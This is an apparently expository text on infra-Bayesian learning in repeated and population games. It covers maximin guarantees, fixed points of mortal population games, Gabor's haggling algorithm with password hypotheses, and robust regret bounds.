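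Other replies narrow the choice. Rothe argues that without a theory of irrational behaviour we have no grounds for excluding anything an irrational opponent might do, which leaves only ε to specify. *Equilibrium under Ambiguity with Multiple Priors* (2022) proposes fixing the shape and size of the belief set in advance and letting equilibrium determine its position. For example, a hunter's beliefs might always span 0.2, with equilibrium determining whether they run from 0 to 0.2 or from 0.8 to 1. Someone must still choose the shape, and in the twice-repeated prisoner's dilemma adding one opponent to the set was enough to end cooperation.

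A deeper objection is that players in equilibrium should know what the others will do. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger prove that if two players know the game, know that both are rational and know each other's beliefs, then those beliefs form a Nash equilibrium. Their theorem assumes that each player's belief is a single distribution, which fails under ambiguity. But Lo's definition shows that there is little room for ambiguity if players with belief sets know as much about each other as the players in the theorem do.

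Klibanoff replies that equilibrium need only ensure that players are not surprised. A baseball batter may know that a pitcher cannot throw a certain pitch, yet not know the exact odds of the others. This is convincing for a first encounter, but less so after thousands of recorded pitches. *Ellsberg Games* avoids the objection, because a player can know which urn the opponent uses without knowing the odds. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk avoid it by assuming ambiguity only about the game.

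Most of these models also describe a single encounter, so they cannot explain how players arrive at their belief sets or whether experience would shrink them. Klibanoff calls the extension to games with several moves the biggest missing piece. He notes Epstein and Le Breton's result that no rule for updating sets of distributions guarantees that an initially optimal plan will still look optimal later. The infra-Bayesian update rule is designed to avoid this inconsistency.

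Rothe does model updating, using a generalisation of Bayes' rule by Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer. If a rational opponent would have made the observed move with probability α, the probability that the opponent is rational changes from 1 − ε to

(1 − ε)α / (1 − (1 − ε)(1 − α))

With ε = 0.1, a move that a rational opponent would certainly make leaves ε at 0.1. A move that it would make half the time raises ε to 0.18, and a move that it would never make raises it to 1. ε can never fall, because the rule assumes that an unpredictable opponent might have been certain to make whatever move the player saw. In the companion paper *Uncertainty aversion and equilibrium in extensive games*, Rothe uses this loss of trust to explain why players respond cautiously after an opponent departs from rational play. But because trust cannot grow, a stag hunter who starts with ε = 0.6 and considers only the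 current round will keep hunting rabbits even if the partner hunts stag every time.

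## What infra-Bayesian learners secure in repeated and population games

In the previous section, an analyst chose the players' belief sets. An infra-Bayesian learner instead starts with a prior over partial models and has to learn by playing which of them hold. The model "the other player may do anything" is true of every opponent, so an agent whose prior gives this model some weight always has at least one true hypothesis.

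### The maximin guarantee

The value of the hypothesis that anything may happen is the maximin payoff, because the agent can play its maximin strategy in every round and no opponent can push its expected payoff lower. An agent that weighs several hypotheses may instead spend some rounds testing those under which it could earn more, and the guarantee then holds only if the tests reduce its payoff only slightly.

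They cause little loss of value if the hypotheses are learnable. A set of hypotheses is learnable if, for any margin ε > 0, a single strategy comes within ε of the value of every hypothesis in the set when γ is close enough to 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, "never defects first" and "anything may happen" are learnable together, because grim trigger secures the full value of the first and, by the earlier calculation, falls only 1 − γ short of the value of the second.

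The infra-Bayesian agent picks the strategy with the highest weighted sum of guarantees. If some strategy falls short by at most ε under every hypothesis, the agent's own weighted sum of shortfalls is therefore at most ε too. No shortfall can be negative, since the value of a hypothesis is the most that any strategy guarantees under it. So for each hypothesis h,

ζ(h) · (shortfall under h) ≤ ε

With ε = 0.001 and a prior weight of 0.1 on the hypothesis "anything may happen", the agent gets at least its maximin payoff minus 0.01 against any opponent. As γ approaches 1, ε shrinks to 0 while the prior stays the same, so the loss vanishes. Kosoy gives such guarantees as her reason for taking the worst case within each hypothesis. If the true environment satisfies one of the agent's learnable hypotheses, a patient agent gets at least the value of that hypothesis, whereas best-case reasoning provides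 no similar guarantee.

Some sets of hypotheses are not learnable, and adding "the other always cooperates" to the two above produces one. Under the new hypothesis the agent can get 3, but only by defecting from the start. Under "never defects first", a single defection may end cooperation for good. The two hypotheses predict the same moves until the agent defects, so no strategy does well under both. The agent still secures the maximin payoff as γ approaches 1, because it will choose between defecting forever, which guarantees 1 against an arbitrary opponent, and some version of grim trigger, which guarantees at least γ.

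The guarantee would have helped the loser in the earlier matching pennies example. Its last remaining hypothesis was that the opponent was tossing a fair coin, which made heads and tails equally good, so it kept showing heads. If it had also put a little weight on the hypothesis that anything may happen, it would have preferred to toss a coin itself. Against a fair coin, this has the same expected payoff as always showing heads, and it also protects the player from an opponent who exploits a predictable choice.

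Other learners can have the same guarantee. Crandall and Goodrich (2010) prove that M-Qubed, a learning algorithm that balances cautious, optimistic and best-response tendencies, earns an average payoff of at least its maximin payoff in the limit. The guarantee is therefore a minimum standard for a good learner.

### Nash payoffs without Nash play

In a two-player game, this minimum standard gives a kind of convergence to equilibrium. If both players are patient infra-Bayesian learners, each gets at least its maximin payoff, or very nearly, and with two players the maximin payoff equals the minimax payoff. The pair of payoffs is also feasible, because the players produced it. By the folk theorem, the learners' payoffs therefore end up in the set of Nash equilibrium payoffs of the repeated game, or on the edge of that set.

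This avoids the grain-of-truth problem, since neither player has to predict the other. Kosoy nevertheless calls the result disappointing. The folk theorem makes nearly everything above the maximin payoff a Nash payoff, so reaching one is a weak guarantee. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, 1 each, 1.1 each and 2 each are all Nash payoffs. To secure 1, a player needs to know only its own payoffs. If it doesn't know them, it can hold one hypothesis for each possible payoff table, each making no assumptions about the other player, and learn which table is right. Kosoy reports that stronger results were hard to get until the haggling proposal, which is part of her research agenda and aims for more than the maximin payoff. Hanna Gabor's *Infra-Bayesian Haggling* sets out this proposal.

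The result also concerns payoffs, not strategies. The earlier agent that relies on "never defects first" gets 2 per round against an unconditional cooperator. That is a Nash payoff, since two grim-trigger players would get the same, but the agent's and the cooperator's strategies are not an equilibrium, because the agent would gain by defecting. Where it applies, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem is stronger, since it covers the play itself.

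The guarantee is most informative in zero-sum games. If both players get at least their maximin payoffs and the payoffs add up to zero, neither can get more. Two patient infra-Bayesian players in matching pennies must therefore both average 0 in the long run, which is their equilibrium payoff. Foster and Young's impossibility theorem, which concerns games of this kind, still holds, but players can get equilibrium payoffs without learning to predict each other. Fictitious play lacks the guarantee, and the two alternating players in the earlier stag hunt example averaged only ½ each. This is below the maximin payoff, so it is not a Nash payoff.

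### Why three players are different

With three or more players, the maximin payoff can be lower than the minimax payoff, and the argument fails at that step. Suppose a courier takes one of two roads, north or south, while two robbers each choose a road to watch. The courier loses its cargo only if both robbers are on its road. Its payoff is 1 if it keeps the cargo and 0 if it loses it.

The courier can guarantee itself ½ by tossing a coin, but no more, because the robbers might both wait on whichever road it favours. Its minimax payoff is higher. If the robbers choose independently, going north with probabilities p and r, they are both on the north road with probability pr and both on the south road with probability (1 − p)(1 − r). The product of these probabilities is at most 1/16, so the smaller is at most ¼. A courier who knows p and r can therefore take the safer road and get through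 at least ¾ of the time.

*Explaining “Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems”* points out that no Nash equilibrium pays a player less than its minimax payoff, because a player receiving less could do better by switching strategies. The courier therefore gets at least ¾ in every Nash equilibrium, but the infra-Bayesian guarantee is only ½. The robbers can hold a learner to ½ by tossing a coin many times before the first round, writing down the results, and both following the list. The courier soon notices that they always travel together, but it still can't tell which road they will take, so it gets through half the time. This payoff meets the infra-Bayesian guarantee but is too low to be a Nash payoff.

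Following a secret list does less harm when the learner faces only one opponent. In matching pennies, a cautious learner breaks even against an opponent who does this, which is the equilibrium payoff of 0. The learner's strategy is still far from a best response, since anyone who had the list would win every round.

### Populations instead of partners

Because the maximin payoff is so easy to secure when the same two players meet repeatedly, Kosoy proposed testing learners in a different setting. In a population game, each role in the stage game belongs to a very large population, such as one of row players and one of column players. In every round, one member of each population is drawn at random to play together. Repeat meetings don't matter, and a player's conduct has a negligible effect on what its future opponents will have seen. Punishing and rewarding opponents is therefore pointless,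 which removes the threats behind the folk theorem. Each player only has to learn a good reply to whatever the other populations are doing.

In the first version all players start together and live forever, discounting later payoffs by γ. In equilibrium, the average strategies of the populations then form a Nash equilibrium of the stage game in every single round. But everyone's history grows longer each round, so the populations never return to a state they were in before. Kosoy's second version, the mortal population game, fixes this. Each round has three steps:

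- Chance forms groups with one player from each population, regardless of age.
- Each player acts as its learning rule prescribes for its own history and adds the outcome to that history.
- Each player dies with probability 1 − γ, and a newcomer with an empty history takes its place.

Players in this version add up their payoffs without discounting. Since a player lives to play at least n more rounds with probability γⁿ, this amounts to discounting by γ. The average player lives for 1/(1 − γ) rounds, or 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

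The state of the game is the list of what share of each population has each possible history. Write μ for this state, and T̂(μ) for the state after everyone has played and before anyone has died. The state in the next round is

T(μ) = γ · T̂(μ) + (1 − γ) · (newcomers with empty histories)

A fixed point is a state with T(μ) = μ. Individuals keep being born, learning and dying, but the mix of histories stays the same.

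### Why a fixed point exists

The existence proof follows the same pattern as the proof for reflective oracles in an earlier section. It uses a continuous map from a compact, convex set into itself, which has a fixed point by Schauder's theorem.

The first step is to prove continuity, meaning that a small change in the mix of histories changes the next round's mix only slightly. Two histories are close if they first differ late, and two mixes are close if they give nearly the same average to every function that varies slowly between close histories. Continuity holds even if a learning rule reacts so sharply to late events that two players whose histories differ only in round 1,000 behave in opposite ways. Only very old players have histories that long, and they are a tiny part of any population. Young players have only finitely many possible histories, and small changes in how common each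 one is have small effects on play.

The set of all states is not compact, because a sequence of populations with older and older members converges to a population of players with infinitely long histories, which no real population can contain. The proof therefore uses only states in which a share (1 − γ)γᵏ of each population has played exactly k rounds. With this age structure fixed, no share of the population can move off to infinite age, so the restricted set is compact. It is also convex, and the map keeps states inside it because deaths and births reproduce the same age structure every round.

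The restriction excludes no important cases, because whatever ages the players start with, the distance from this age structure is multiplied by γ each round. At γ = 0.99, the distance falls below 1% of its initial size within 500 rounds.

The theorem holds for any learning rule, including poor ones. For example, a population that always hunts rabbit is at a fixed point. We can connect fixed points with equilibrium only if the rule can learn something.

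### From fixed points to Nash equilibria

At a fixed point, the opponents' mix of behaviour stays the same and each opponent is drawn at random every round, so one player sees the others' moves as independent draws from a fixed distribution. Suppose the learning rule eventually leads a player to a best response against such draws. As γ approaches 1, players live longer, and nearly all of them are experienced enough to have learned. Nearly everyone is then playing a best response to the average behaviour of the other populations, so the averages approach a Nash equilibrium of the stage game.

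In the prisoner's dilemma, this means that almost everyone defects. In the stag hunt, suppose that newcomers hunt stag and experienced players hunt stag if at least half of their past partners did. Under this rule, everyone hunting stag is a fixed point at any γ.

A second fixed point lies near the rabbit equilibrium. Newcomers still hunt stag there, and so do a few young players who happened to meet newcomers, while everyone else hunts rabbit. The share of players hunting stag in this state is about 16% at γ = 0.9 and about 1% at γ = 0.99, and it goes to 0 as γ approaches 1.

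A third fixed point lies near one half when γ is close to 1, and corresponds to the mixed equilibrium. A population won't stay there for long. If slightly more players than this fraction hunt stag, their partners see more stag hunters and hunt stag more often, so the deviation grows.

The same learning rule can thus lead to either 2 per round or about 1, depending on how the population starts, and the theorem gives no reason to expect the better outcome.

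### What nobody has proved

The theorem shows only that fixed points exist. Kosoy listed the questions it leaves open: whether fixed points attract nearby states, whether play converges from all or almost all starting points, whether every Nash equilibrium corresponds to a fixed point, and whether stricter notions of equilibrium have some counterpart in the dynamics. In the stag hunt example, all three equilibria correspond to fixed points, but only the two pure equilibria are stable. This example doesn't answer the questions for games in general.

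The continuity proof also gives a limited stability result. If the states of all but one population were frozen, each round would bring any two possible states of the remaining population closer together by at least a factor of γ, so that population would converge to a single state. But all the populations learn at once, so this argument does not show that they converge together.

For two-player zero-sum games, Kosoy argues that convergence is guaranteed if the players are infra-Bayesian learners with suitable priors, because each can easily learn to secure its maximin payoff. She contrasts this with evolutionary game theory, where successful strategies spread by reproduction and a population playing rock-paper-scissors may cycle forever. Her argument is a sketch that determines the players' payoffs, as in the repeated game, but showing that the mix of actions stops changing takes a further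 step. She also expects convergence to survive small changes to a zero-sum game, and hopes that something similar holds for general games under mild conditions.

She later offered the open questions as a research topic and suggested starting with proofs or simulations for fictitious play. No published answer seems to have followed. Economists have studied closely related models since the 1990s, with players who live for a fixed or random number of rounds, and some of their findings bear on the question about stricter equilibria. Several of these equilibria assume that players ignore weakly dominated strategies. Players in learning models may not ignore them, because a rational player may try such a strategy as an experiment, and may never collect enough data to be sure that others don't use it. These models mostly concern games in which a player sees the outcome but not what its opponents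 would have done elsewhere in the game. In a mortal population game with simultaneous moves, every player sees its opponents' actions and has less reason to experiment.

### Do infra-Bayesian learners do better here?

One motivation for studying these games was the hypothesis that infra-Bayesian agents have an advantage over Bayesian ones in repeated play, perhaps because they converge more reliably to Nash equilibria. The fixed-point argument does not support this hypothesis, because it requires only that the learner play a best response to independent draws. A player can do this by assuming that the next opponent will act like a randomly chosen past one. This method, called fictitious play, dates from 1951 (Shoham, Powers and Grenager, 2006). Kosoy notes that any Bayesian whose prior includes all processes of independent draws will do equally well.

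Bayesians succeed here because nobody reacts to any particular player at a fixed point, so "independent draws with some unknown frequencies" is a complete and true description of the world. A partial model therefore adds nothing. In repeated games, Bayesians fail when the opponent's strategy lies outside their hypothesis class, typically because the opponent reacts to them.

Infra-Bayesian learners could still have an advantage away from fixed points, where the mix of behaviour is changing and the assumption of a fixed mix is false. Suppose a frequency counter in matching pennies wants the coins to match, and the other population alternates between heads and tails, starting with heads. Before each even round the counter has seen one more head than tails, so it shows heads and loses. Before each odd round it has seen equal numbers and, if it tosses a coin, breaks even on average. It averages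 −½ per round, while an infra-Bayesian learner would be guaranteed an average of at least 0 and might find the pattern.

But a Bayesian whose prior included alternating opponents would also find the pattern, and M-Qubed would get at least 0 too. Norman's result on coordination games means that Bayesian players can sometimes reach equilibrium even in the repeated game, against opponents who react.

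## Infra-Bayesian haggling: the algorithm and what is proved about it

Against an arbitrary opponent, an infra-Bayesian learner is guaranteed only its maximin payoff. Hanna Gabor's *Infra-Bayesian Haggling*, a May 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a learner that aims for more. Gabor wrote it as a scholar at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, expanding a draft by Kosoy, who had the original idea. The post proves two propositions about a single learner in an unknown environment. Its claims about how several such learners behave when they meet are conjectures supported by informal arguments.

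### The five steps

The players repeat a game with finitely many actions. Each knows its own payoff for every combination of actions, but need not know anyone else's, and each sees what the others did. An agent holds a finite set H of hypotheses about the others and a prior ζ over them. Different agents may have different sets and different priors. The agent then works as follows:

1. Find the hypotheses in H that fit everything observed so far.
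2. Among these, keep the ones with the highest value.
3. Draw one of them, h, with probabilities in proportion to ζ.
4. Compute the optimal policy on the assumption that h is true.
5. Follow this policy until an observation refutes h, then return to step 1.

The value of a hypothesis is, as before, the best payoff the agent can guarantee itself if the hypothesis is true. Gabor calls the value of the current hypothesis the agent's demand. A refuted hypothesis never becomes consistent again, so the demand can only fall or stay the same, like the asking price of a seller who starts high.

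The infra-Bayesian agents of earlier sections weighted the guarantee under each hypothesis by its prior probability, but a haggling agent uses the prior ζ only to choose between hypotheses of equal value. Even if it assigns a probability of one in a million to "the other player always cooperates", it begins the prisoner's dilemma by defecting, because that hypothesis has value 3 and every other hypothesis has a lower value.

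### Hypotheses as small machines

Gabor wanted hypotheses that lie between two extremes. "The others will always play this combination of actions" cannot express any reaction to what the agent does. A rule that gives the others' probabilities after every possible history can express all reactions, but such rules are too fine-grained to work with. Her compromise is the regular decision process, which has six parts:

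- a finite set S of states
- a finite set A of actions for the agent
- a finite set O of observations, which in a game are the combinations of actions the others may take
- an initial state s₀
- an observation kernel B, which gives a probability distribution over O for each state and action
- a transition function T, which gives the next state for each state, action and observation.

Each state summarizes the history so far. The agent can always work out which state a hypothesis is in, because T depends only on what the agent has done and seen. Tit-for-tat, for instance, needs two states, one for each move the agent may have made in the previous round.

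In an infra-RDP, the infra-Bayesian version, B(s, a) is a credal set instead of a single distribution. The post's results concern a simpler kind, the sharp infra-RDP, in which B(s, a) is a set of possible observations, equivalent to the credal set of all distributions over those observations. An observation outside B(s, a) refutes a hypothesis, and nothing else does, so an agent needs no statistics to refute one.

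Gabor includes the hypothesis that anything may happen, written ⊤ ("top"), in every agent's hypothesis set. It has a single state in which every observation is possible, so no observation can refute it and the agent always has at least one hypothesis left.

The earlier hypothesis "the other returns cooperation in the next round" is a sharp infra-RDP with two states:

| State | If the agent cooperates | If the agent defects |
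| --- | --- | --- |
| s₀: the agent has just defected, or play is beginning | Other may do anything; go to s₁ | Other may do anything; stay in s₀ |
| s₁: the agent has just cooperated | Other cooperates; stay in s₁ | Other cooperates; go to s₀ |

### A run by hand

Suppose an agent in the prisoner's dilemma has γ = 0.9 and three hypotheses, and its opponent plays tit-for-tat. Under "the other always cooperates", the value is 3 and the optimal policy is to defect. Under "the other returns cooperation", the value is 2γ = 1.8 and the optimal policy is to cooperate. Under ⊤, the value is 1 and the optimal policy is to defect.

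| Round | Hypothesis in use | Agent | Tit-for-tat | Payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Always cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | 3 |
| 1 | Always cooperates | Defects | Defects | 1 |
| 2 | Returns cooperation | Cooperates | Defects | 0 |
| 3 onwards | Returns cooperation | Cooperates | Cooperates | 2 |

The opponent's defection in round 1 refutes the first hypothesis, and the agent lowers its demand from 3 to 1.8. The defection in round 2 refutes nothing, because "returns cooperation" has no guarantee for the round after the agent has defected. From round 3 on, the guarantee holds in every round. The discounted payoff is 0.1 × (3 + 0.9) + 2 × 0.729, or about 1.85, slightly more than the agent's final demand.

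If the opponent plays grim trigger instead, the first three rounds look the same. In round 3 grim trigger defects again, which refutes "returns cooperation", and from round 4 the agent acts on ⊤, defects and gets 1 per round. Of the agent's three hypotheses, only ⊤ is true of this opponent, and the agent ends up with the payoff that ⊤ guarantees.

The outcome changes if the agent also has the hypothesis "the other plays grim trigger", whose value is 2 before play begins. After round 1 this is the most rewarding hypothesis left, so the agent adopts it. But the agent has already defected twice, so the hypothesis now predicts that the other will defect forever, and the best reply is to defect forever too. The agent then gets 1 per round, and the hypothesis is never refuted because it is true.

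Gabor excludes such traps by requiring that hypotheses be resettable. An infra-RDP is resettable if from every state s the agent has some policy that eventually brings it back to s₀. The grim-trigger hypothesis is not resettable, because it has a state for "the agent has defected" with no way out. "The other never defects first", which worked well for the cautious agent in earlier sections, fails for the same reason. "The other returns cooperation" is resettable, because a single defection leads back to s₀.

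Resettability restricts what agents can believe, but real opponents may respond to past actions in ways an agent cannot undo. Gabor acknowledges that irreversible actions are common when other agents have memories. Her algorithm needs some such condition because it tries hypotheses one after another, and trying one must not ruin its chances under the others, though she notes that conditions weaker than resettability would also suffice.

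### Password hypotheses

Another kind of hypothesis does most of the work in Gabor's conjectures. Suppose the game has a single efficient outcome, as the stag hunt does. A simple password hypothesis claims that once the agent has played a certain sequence of actions, the password, the others will play their part of the efficient outcome for as long as the agent plays its own. For the password "rabbit, stag" the machine is:

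| State | If the agent hunts stag | If the agent hunts rabbit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| s₀: nothing entered | Other may do anything; stay in s₀ | Other may do anything; go to s₁ |
| s₁: "rabbit" entered | Other may do anything; go to s₂ | Other may do anything; go to s₀ |
| s₂: password complete | Other hunts stag; stay in s₂ | Other may do anything; go to s₀ |

A password of length n needs n + 1 states. Each correct entry moves the machine one state forward, and any mistake sends it back to s₀, so the hypothesis is resettable. In the worst case, the agent gets 1 and then 0 while it enters "rabbit, stag", and 2 in every later round. The value is therefore (1 − γ) + 2γ², which is about 1.97 at γ = 0.99 and approaches 2 as the agent becomes more patient.

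When a game has several efficient outcomes, a loop of states replaces the last state. Each state in the loop specifies one action for the agent and one for each of the other players, who keep to their actions as long as the agent keeps to its own. In the prisoner's dilemma, a loop of four rounds might have the other player cooperate throughout while the agent cooperates three times and defects once. The agent's demand is then close to 2.25.

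Ordinary partners don't wait for a password such as "rabbit, stag", but the passwords are useful because there are so many of them. An agent whose only hopeful hypothesis is "the other hunts stag whenever I do" discards it the first time it hunts stag alone, even if the partner would have been ready a few rounds later. With 2ⁿ passwords of length n, an agent can try for the same outcome many times. A password hypothesis comes true if the partner happens to start hunting stag for good just as the agent finishes entering the password. Gabor conjectures that two haggling agents will usually coordinate in this way.

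Her algorithm needs a small change for this to work. She wants agents to draw passwords at random in step 3, but at any fixed γ different passwords have slightly different values. At γ = 0.99, the one-letter password "rabbit" is worth 1.99 and "stag" is worth 1.98, so step 2 would always keep "rabbit" and drop "stag", and the prior would have almost no effect on which password an agent chooses. The draw works as intended if agents rank hypotheses by the limit of their value as γ approaches 1, because all the simple passwords are then worth 2.

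### The two propositions

Both propositions compare the algorithm's payoff with V(h, γ), the value of a true hypothesis h. A policy for h assigns one action to each state of h, U is the agent's discounted payoff, and σ is the joint behaviour of the other players. The other players may react to the entire history and to the agent's current action, as long as h allows every move they make.

Proposition 1 assumes that H is finite, that the true environment satisfies some hypothesis h in H, and that the prior gives h non-zero weight. If π is the policy that the algorithm produces, then

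lim (γ → 1) min over σ allowed by h of U(π, σ, γ) ≥ lim (γ → 1) V(h, γ).

Proposition 2 concerns the infinite set H of all sharp infra-RDPs. It states that H is the union of finite subsets H_γ, one for each γ in [0, 1), such that if the true environment satisfies a hypothesis h in H with positive prior weight, the inequality of Proposition 1 holds when the agent runs the algorithm on H_γ. The agent's policy now depends on γ.

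Propositions 1 and 2 are proved only for resettable hypotheses, although their statements omit this condition. The proof of Proposition 1 assumes that every hypothesis the agent tries is resettable, and the inequality fails without this assumption in the grim-trigger run above. The proof of Proposition 2 relies on Proposition 1.

The inequality holds for every true hypothesis, so a patient haggler gets at least the value of the best true hypothesis. Against tit-for-tat, the agent with three hypotheses is guaranteed 2 per round in the limit. The inequality holds even against an opponent who knows the agent's algorithm and tries to harm it, as long as the opponent's behavior stays within h.

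Proposition 2 follows from Proposition 1. The sharp infra-RDPs can be numbered because each is a finite object. For the first j of them, Proposition 1 gives a threshold t_j such that an agent with γ above t_j falls at most 1/j short of the value of any of them that is true. The agent uses the longest initial part of the list whose threshold its γ exceeds. As γ approaches 1, this part eventually includes any given hypothesis, and the shortfall goes to 0.

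An agent with a given γ therefore considers only a fixed finite set of hypotheses. Gabor would like a single policy that works for every γ and takes up new hypotheses over time. But with such a policy, two agents who had settled on an efficient outcome would each occasionally depart from it to test a more rewarding hypothesis, and each departure might refute the hypothesis the other relied on. She hopes that longer passwords, which the agents would start considering later, would let them settle again.

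### Why the first proposition holds

If h is a true hypothesis, play against any opponent it allows never refutes it. So h is always a candidate in step 2, and every hypothesis the agent acts on has a value of at least V(h, γ). Each refutation removes a hypothesis for good, so there are fewer refutations than hypotheses. The remaining worry is that the agent might lose a lot while acting on a false hypothesis, perhaps for a very long time.

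Suppose the agent is acting on a hypothesis g that will later turn out false. Until the refuting observation arrives, everything that happens is consistent with g, so we can follow play through the states of g. We take the state at the start of this stretch and find the last time play returns to it. The rounds in between form a cycle. We then do the same from the next state, and so on. No state can start two cycles, so if N is the largest number of states in any hypothesis, the stretch consists of at most N cycles joined by single steps.

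However long a hypothesis g survives, the agent receives roughly the payoff it demanded in each cycle, even if g is false. During the cycle the agent follows the optimal policy for g, and the others make only moves that g allows. If they repeated the same moves forever, g would allow that too, so the payoff over the cycle can't be lower than what g guarantees from the state where the cycle starts. Because the game is resettable, the agent could return to s₀ from any state within N rounds and start again. The guarantee from that state is therefore at most (1 − γ)NR below V(g, γ), where R is the largest difference between two of the agent's payoffs.

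It remains to add up the losses relative to V(h, γ), writing |H| for the number of hypotheses:

- The joining steps and the refutations take up at most |H|(N + 1) rounds, each of which costs at most (1 − γ)R.
- There are at most N|H| cycles, each of which costs at most (1 − γ)NR.
- After the last refutation, the agent keeps one hypothesis forever and loses at most (1 − γ)NR, because it may have to reset first.

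If at least one hypothesis has two or more states, the total loss is at most 3(1 − γ)|H|N²R. The other factors are fixed, so the loss goes to 0 as γ approaches 1.

The bound is of little use unless the agent is extremely patient. In the run above, with three hypotheses, at most two states and payoffs from 0 to 3, it is 108(1 − γ), which is about 0.01 at γ = 0.9999 but exceeds the whole range of payoffs at γ = 0.9. In the stag hunt, an agent with ⊤ and all passwords of up to ten letters has 2,048 hypotheses with up to 11 states. The bound guarantees a loss below 0.1 only if the agent cares about roughly the next 15 million rounds. The bound is loose, since entering every password once would take about 18,000 rounds, but even that search would be too long at γ = 0.999.

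### Optimism across hypotheses, caution within them

The agent assumes the worst within each hypothesis but picks the hypothesis with the highest worst-case reward. Learning theorists call this way of choosing a hypothesis "optimism in the face of uncertainty". The same principle is used in multi-armed bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options ("arms") with unknown average rewards. The standard method there is the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm. In the version in Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), the learner adds a bonus of 2√(ln N / t) to each arm's average reward so far and picks the arm with the highest sum. Here N is the total number of rounds and t is the number of times the learner has tried that arm. With 1,000 rounds and rewards between −1 and 1, the bonus is about 1.66 after 10 tries and 0.26 after 400.

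Kosoy explains why this works. If the optimistic estimate is accurate, the learner gets the best it could have hoped for. If it isn't, the learner finds out and the estimate shrinks, which can't happen too often. Haggling uses the same reasoning with hypotheses in place of arms. Either the opponent behaves as the demand requires, or the agent rules out one of finitely many hypotheses.

This argument would fail if agents were optimistic within hypotheses, because optimism is safe only about claims that experience can refute. A stag hunter who judged ⊤ ("anything may happen") by its best case would value it at 2, since the partner might always hunt stag. The hunter would then hunt stag, and if the partner hunted rabbit every time, it would get 0 per round forever without ever refuting ⊤.

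Gabor nevertheless regards the reliance on UCB as the biggest obstacle to a natural theory, partly because of the work she set out to improve on. The strongest earlier results on cooperation between programs, known as modal combat, concern agents designed for a specific game, and she wants cooperation to follow from general rules of reasoning. A theorem that held only when every player used the same optimistic procedure would have a milder version of the same problem. She therefore asks for the broadest natural class of infra-Bayesian learning algorithms that would converge the same way.

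In her review of *Infra-Bayesian Haggling*, Kosoy, who discloses that she guided the work, describes two possible directions for further research. Researchers could make convergence to the haggling outcome a requirement and look for algorithms that meet it with reasonable amounts of data and computation. Or they might show that convergence follows from requirements that make sense for a single agent, such as a bound on how far its payoff may fall short of the value of a true hypothesis. She adds that the argument for convergence is still informal and that nobody has yet stated even a rigorous conjecture.

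The second way would need more than Proposition 1. An agent that hunts rabbit for a thousand rounds and only then begins to haggle satisfies the same inequality, because a thousand rounds carry no weight in the limit. The inequality therefore does not determine the order or timing of an agent's demands, and whether two learners coordinate may depend on these.

### From impossible to unlikely

The toy model cannot represent chance. Gabor gives the example of an opponent in the prisoner's dilemma who defects with a small probability ε in every round. The only sharp hypothesis that describes this opponent is ⊤. The closest the model can get is an opponent who cooperates n − 1 times and then defects once.

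This can substantially reduce the agent's payoff. Suppose a partner in the stag hunt hunts stag with probability 0.95 in each round, whatever the agent does. Hunting stag is then worth 1.9 per round on average. The hypothesis that the partner always hunts stag fails after 20 rounds on average. A more tolerant hypothesis, that the partner misses at most once in any block of ten rounds, fails in about 9% of blocks. Every sharp hypothesis that guarantees more than 1 per round must rule out some behavior, and a partner who misses at random will eventually do what it rules out. The agent ends up with ⊤ and hunts rabbit for 1 per round.

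The toy model also leaves out the agent's own randomness. A policy assigns a definite action to each state, and the other players may respond to that action. In matching pennies, ⊤ is therefore worth −1, so the guarantee of 0 from the previous section does not hold. This makes no difference in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, because a single action already secures the maximin payoff.

To allow for chance, a haggler needs hypotheses such as "if I hunt stag, the other does so with probability at least 0.9", and a rule for when the evidence is strong enough to reject them. Kosoy and her colleagues have studied this problem under the names "imprecise" and "robust" learning. In their basic model, each hypothesis assigns a credal set to every arm. In each round, an adversary picks any distribution from the true hypothesis's set for the chosen arm, and can base its choice on the whole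 history. Regret is the total the agent would have got by earning the true hypothesis's value in every round, minus what it actually got. An algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T therefore has the same kind of guarantee as in Proposition 1, but in a setting that allows for chance.

Kosoy proves a regret bound of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, for credal sets defined by linear equations. The bound doesn't cover the hypothesis about the stag hunter, because "at least 0.9" is an inequality. With only two possible outcomes, such as stag or rabbit, a linear equation either fixes the probability exactly or doesn't constrain it at all. Kosoy notes that simple problems built from inequalities on the average reward often have poor regret.

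*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives a more general treatment that allows any closed convex sets. Its algorithm uses a statistical counterpart to refutation. It keeps a running estimate of how the environment responds to each action. Each round, it measures the distance from this estimate to the nearest distribution each hypothesis allows, and adds that distance to the hypothesis's total. It drops a hypothesis once its total exceeds a limit, which can be ln(2|H|/δ) when there are finitely many hypotheses, where δ is the accepted probability of error. The total never decreases, so here too a refuted hypothesis stays refuted.

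For 100 hypotheses and δ = 0.01, the limit is about 9.9. Suppose the agent keeps hunting stag, the estimate is accurate, and the hypothesis is that the partner hunts stag with probability at least 0.99. If the true probability is 0.5, the algorithm drops the hypothesis after about 44 rounds. If it is 0.95, this takes about 1,260 rounds, but the agent loses little in the meantime, since it demands 1.98 and gets 1.9. At a true probability of 0.95, the algorithm keeps the hypothesis "at least 0.9", because 0.95 lies inside that hypothesis's set and adds nothing to the sum.

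The estimate comes from a simulated betting market. Each hypothesis is a bettor that would reliably make money if it were true and the market's predictions were far from it. Since the total wealth is constant, no bettor can profit forever, so the predictions must approach what the true hypotheses allow. Appel and Kosoy add a pessimistic bettor that profits when the market overestimates rewards, because predictions can be consistent with the true hypotheses and still be too high. For example, if a true hypothesis implies only that an arm yields at least 0.7, a prediction of 0.9 is consistent with it even when the arm always yields 0.8.

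Appel and Kosoy also obtain regret of order √T for environments with states, in which what happens depends on earlier moves. This brings their results closer to repeated games, but they assume that the environment starts afresh after a fixed number of rounds. Opponents in a repeated game do not start afresh, so a haggler has to steer its hypotheses back to s₀ by its own actions. Gabor lists the extension to random behaviour for all resettable infra-RDPs as an open task, and Appel and Kosoy's result covers only part of it.

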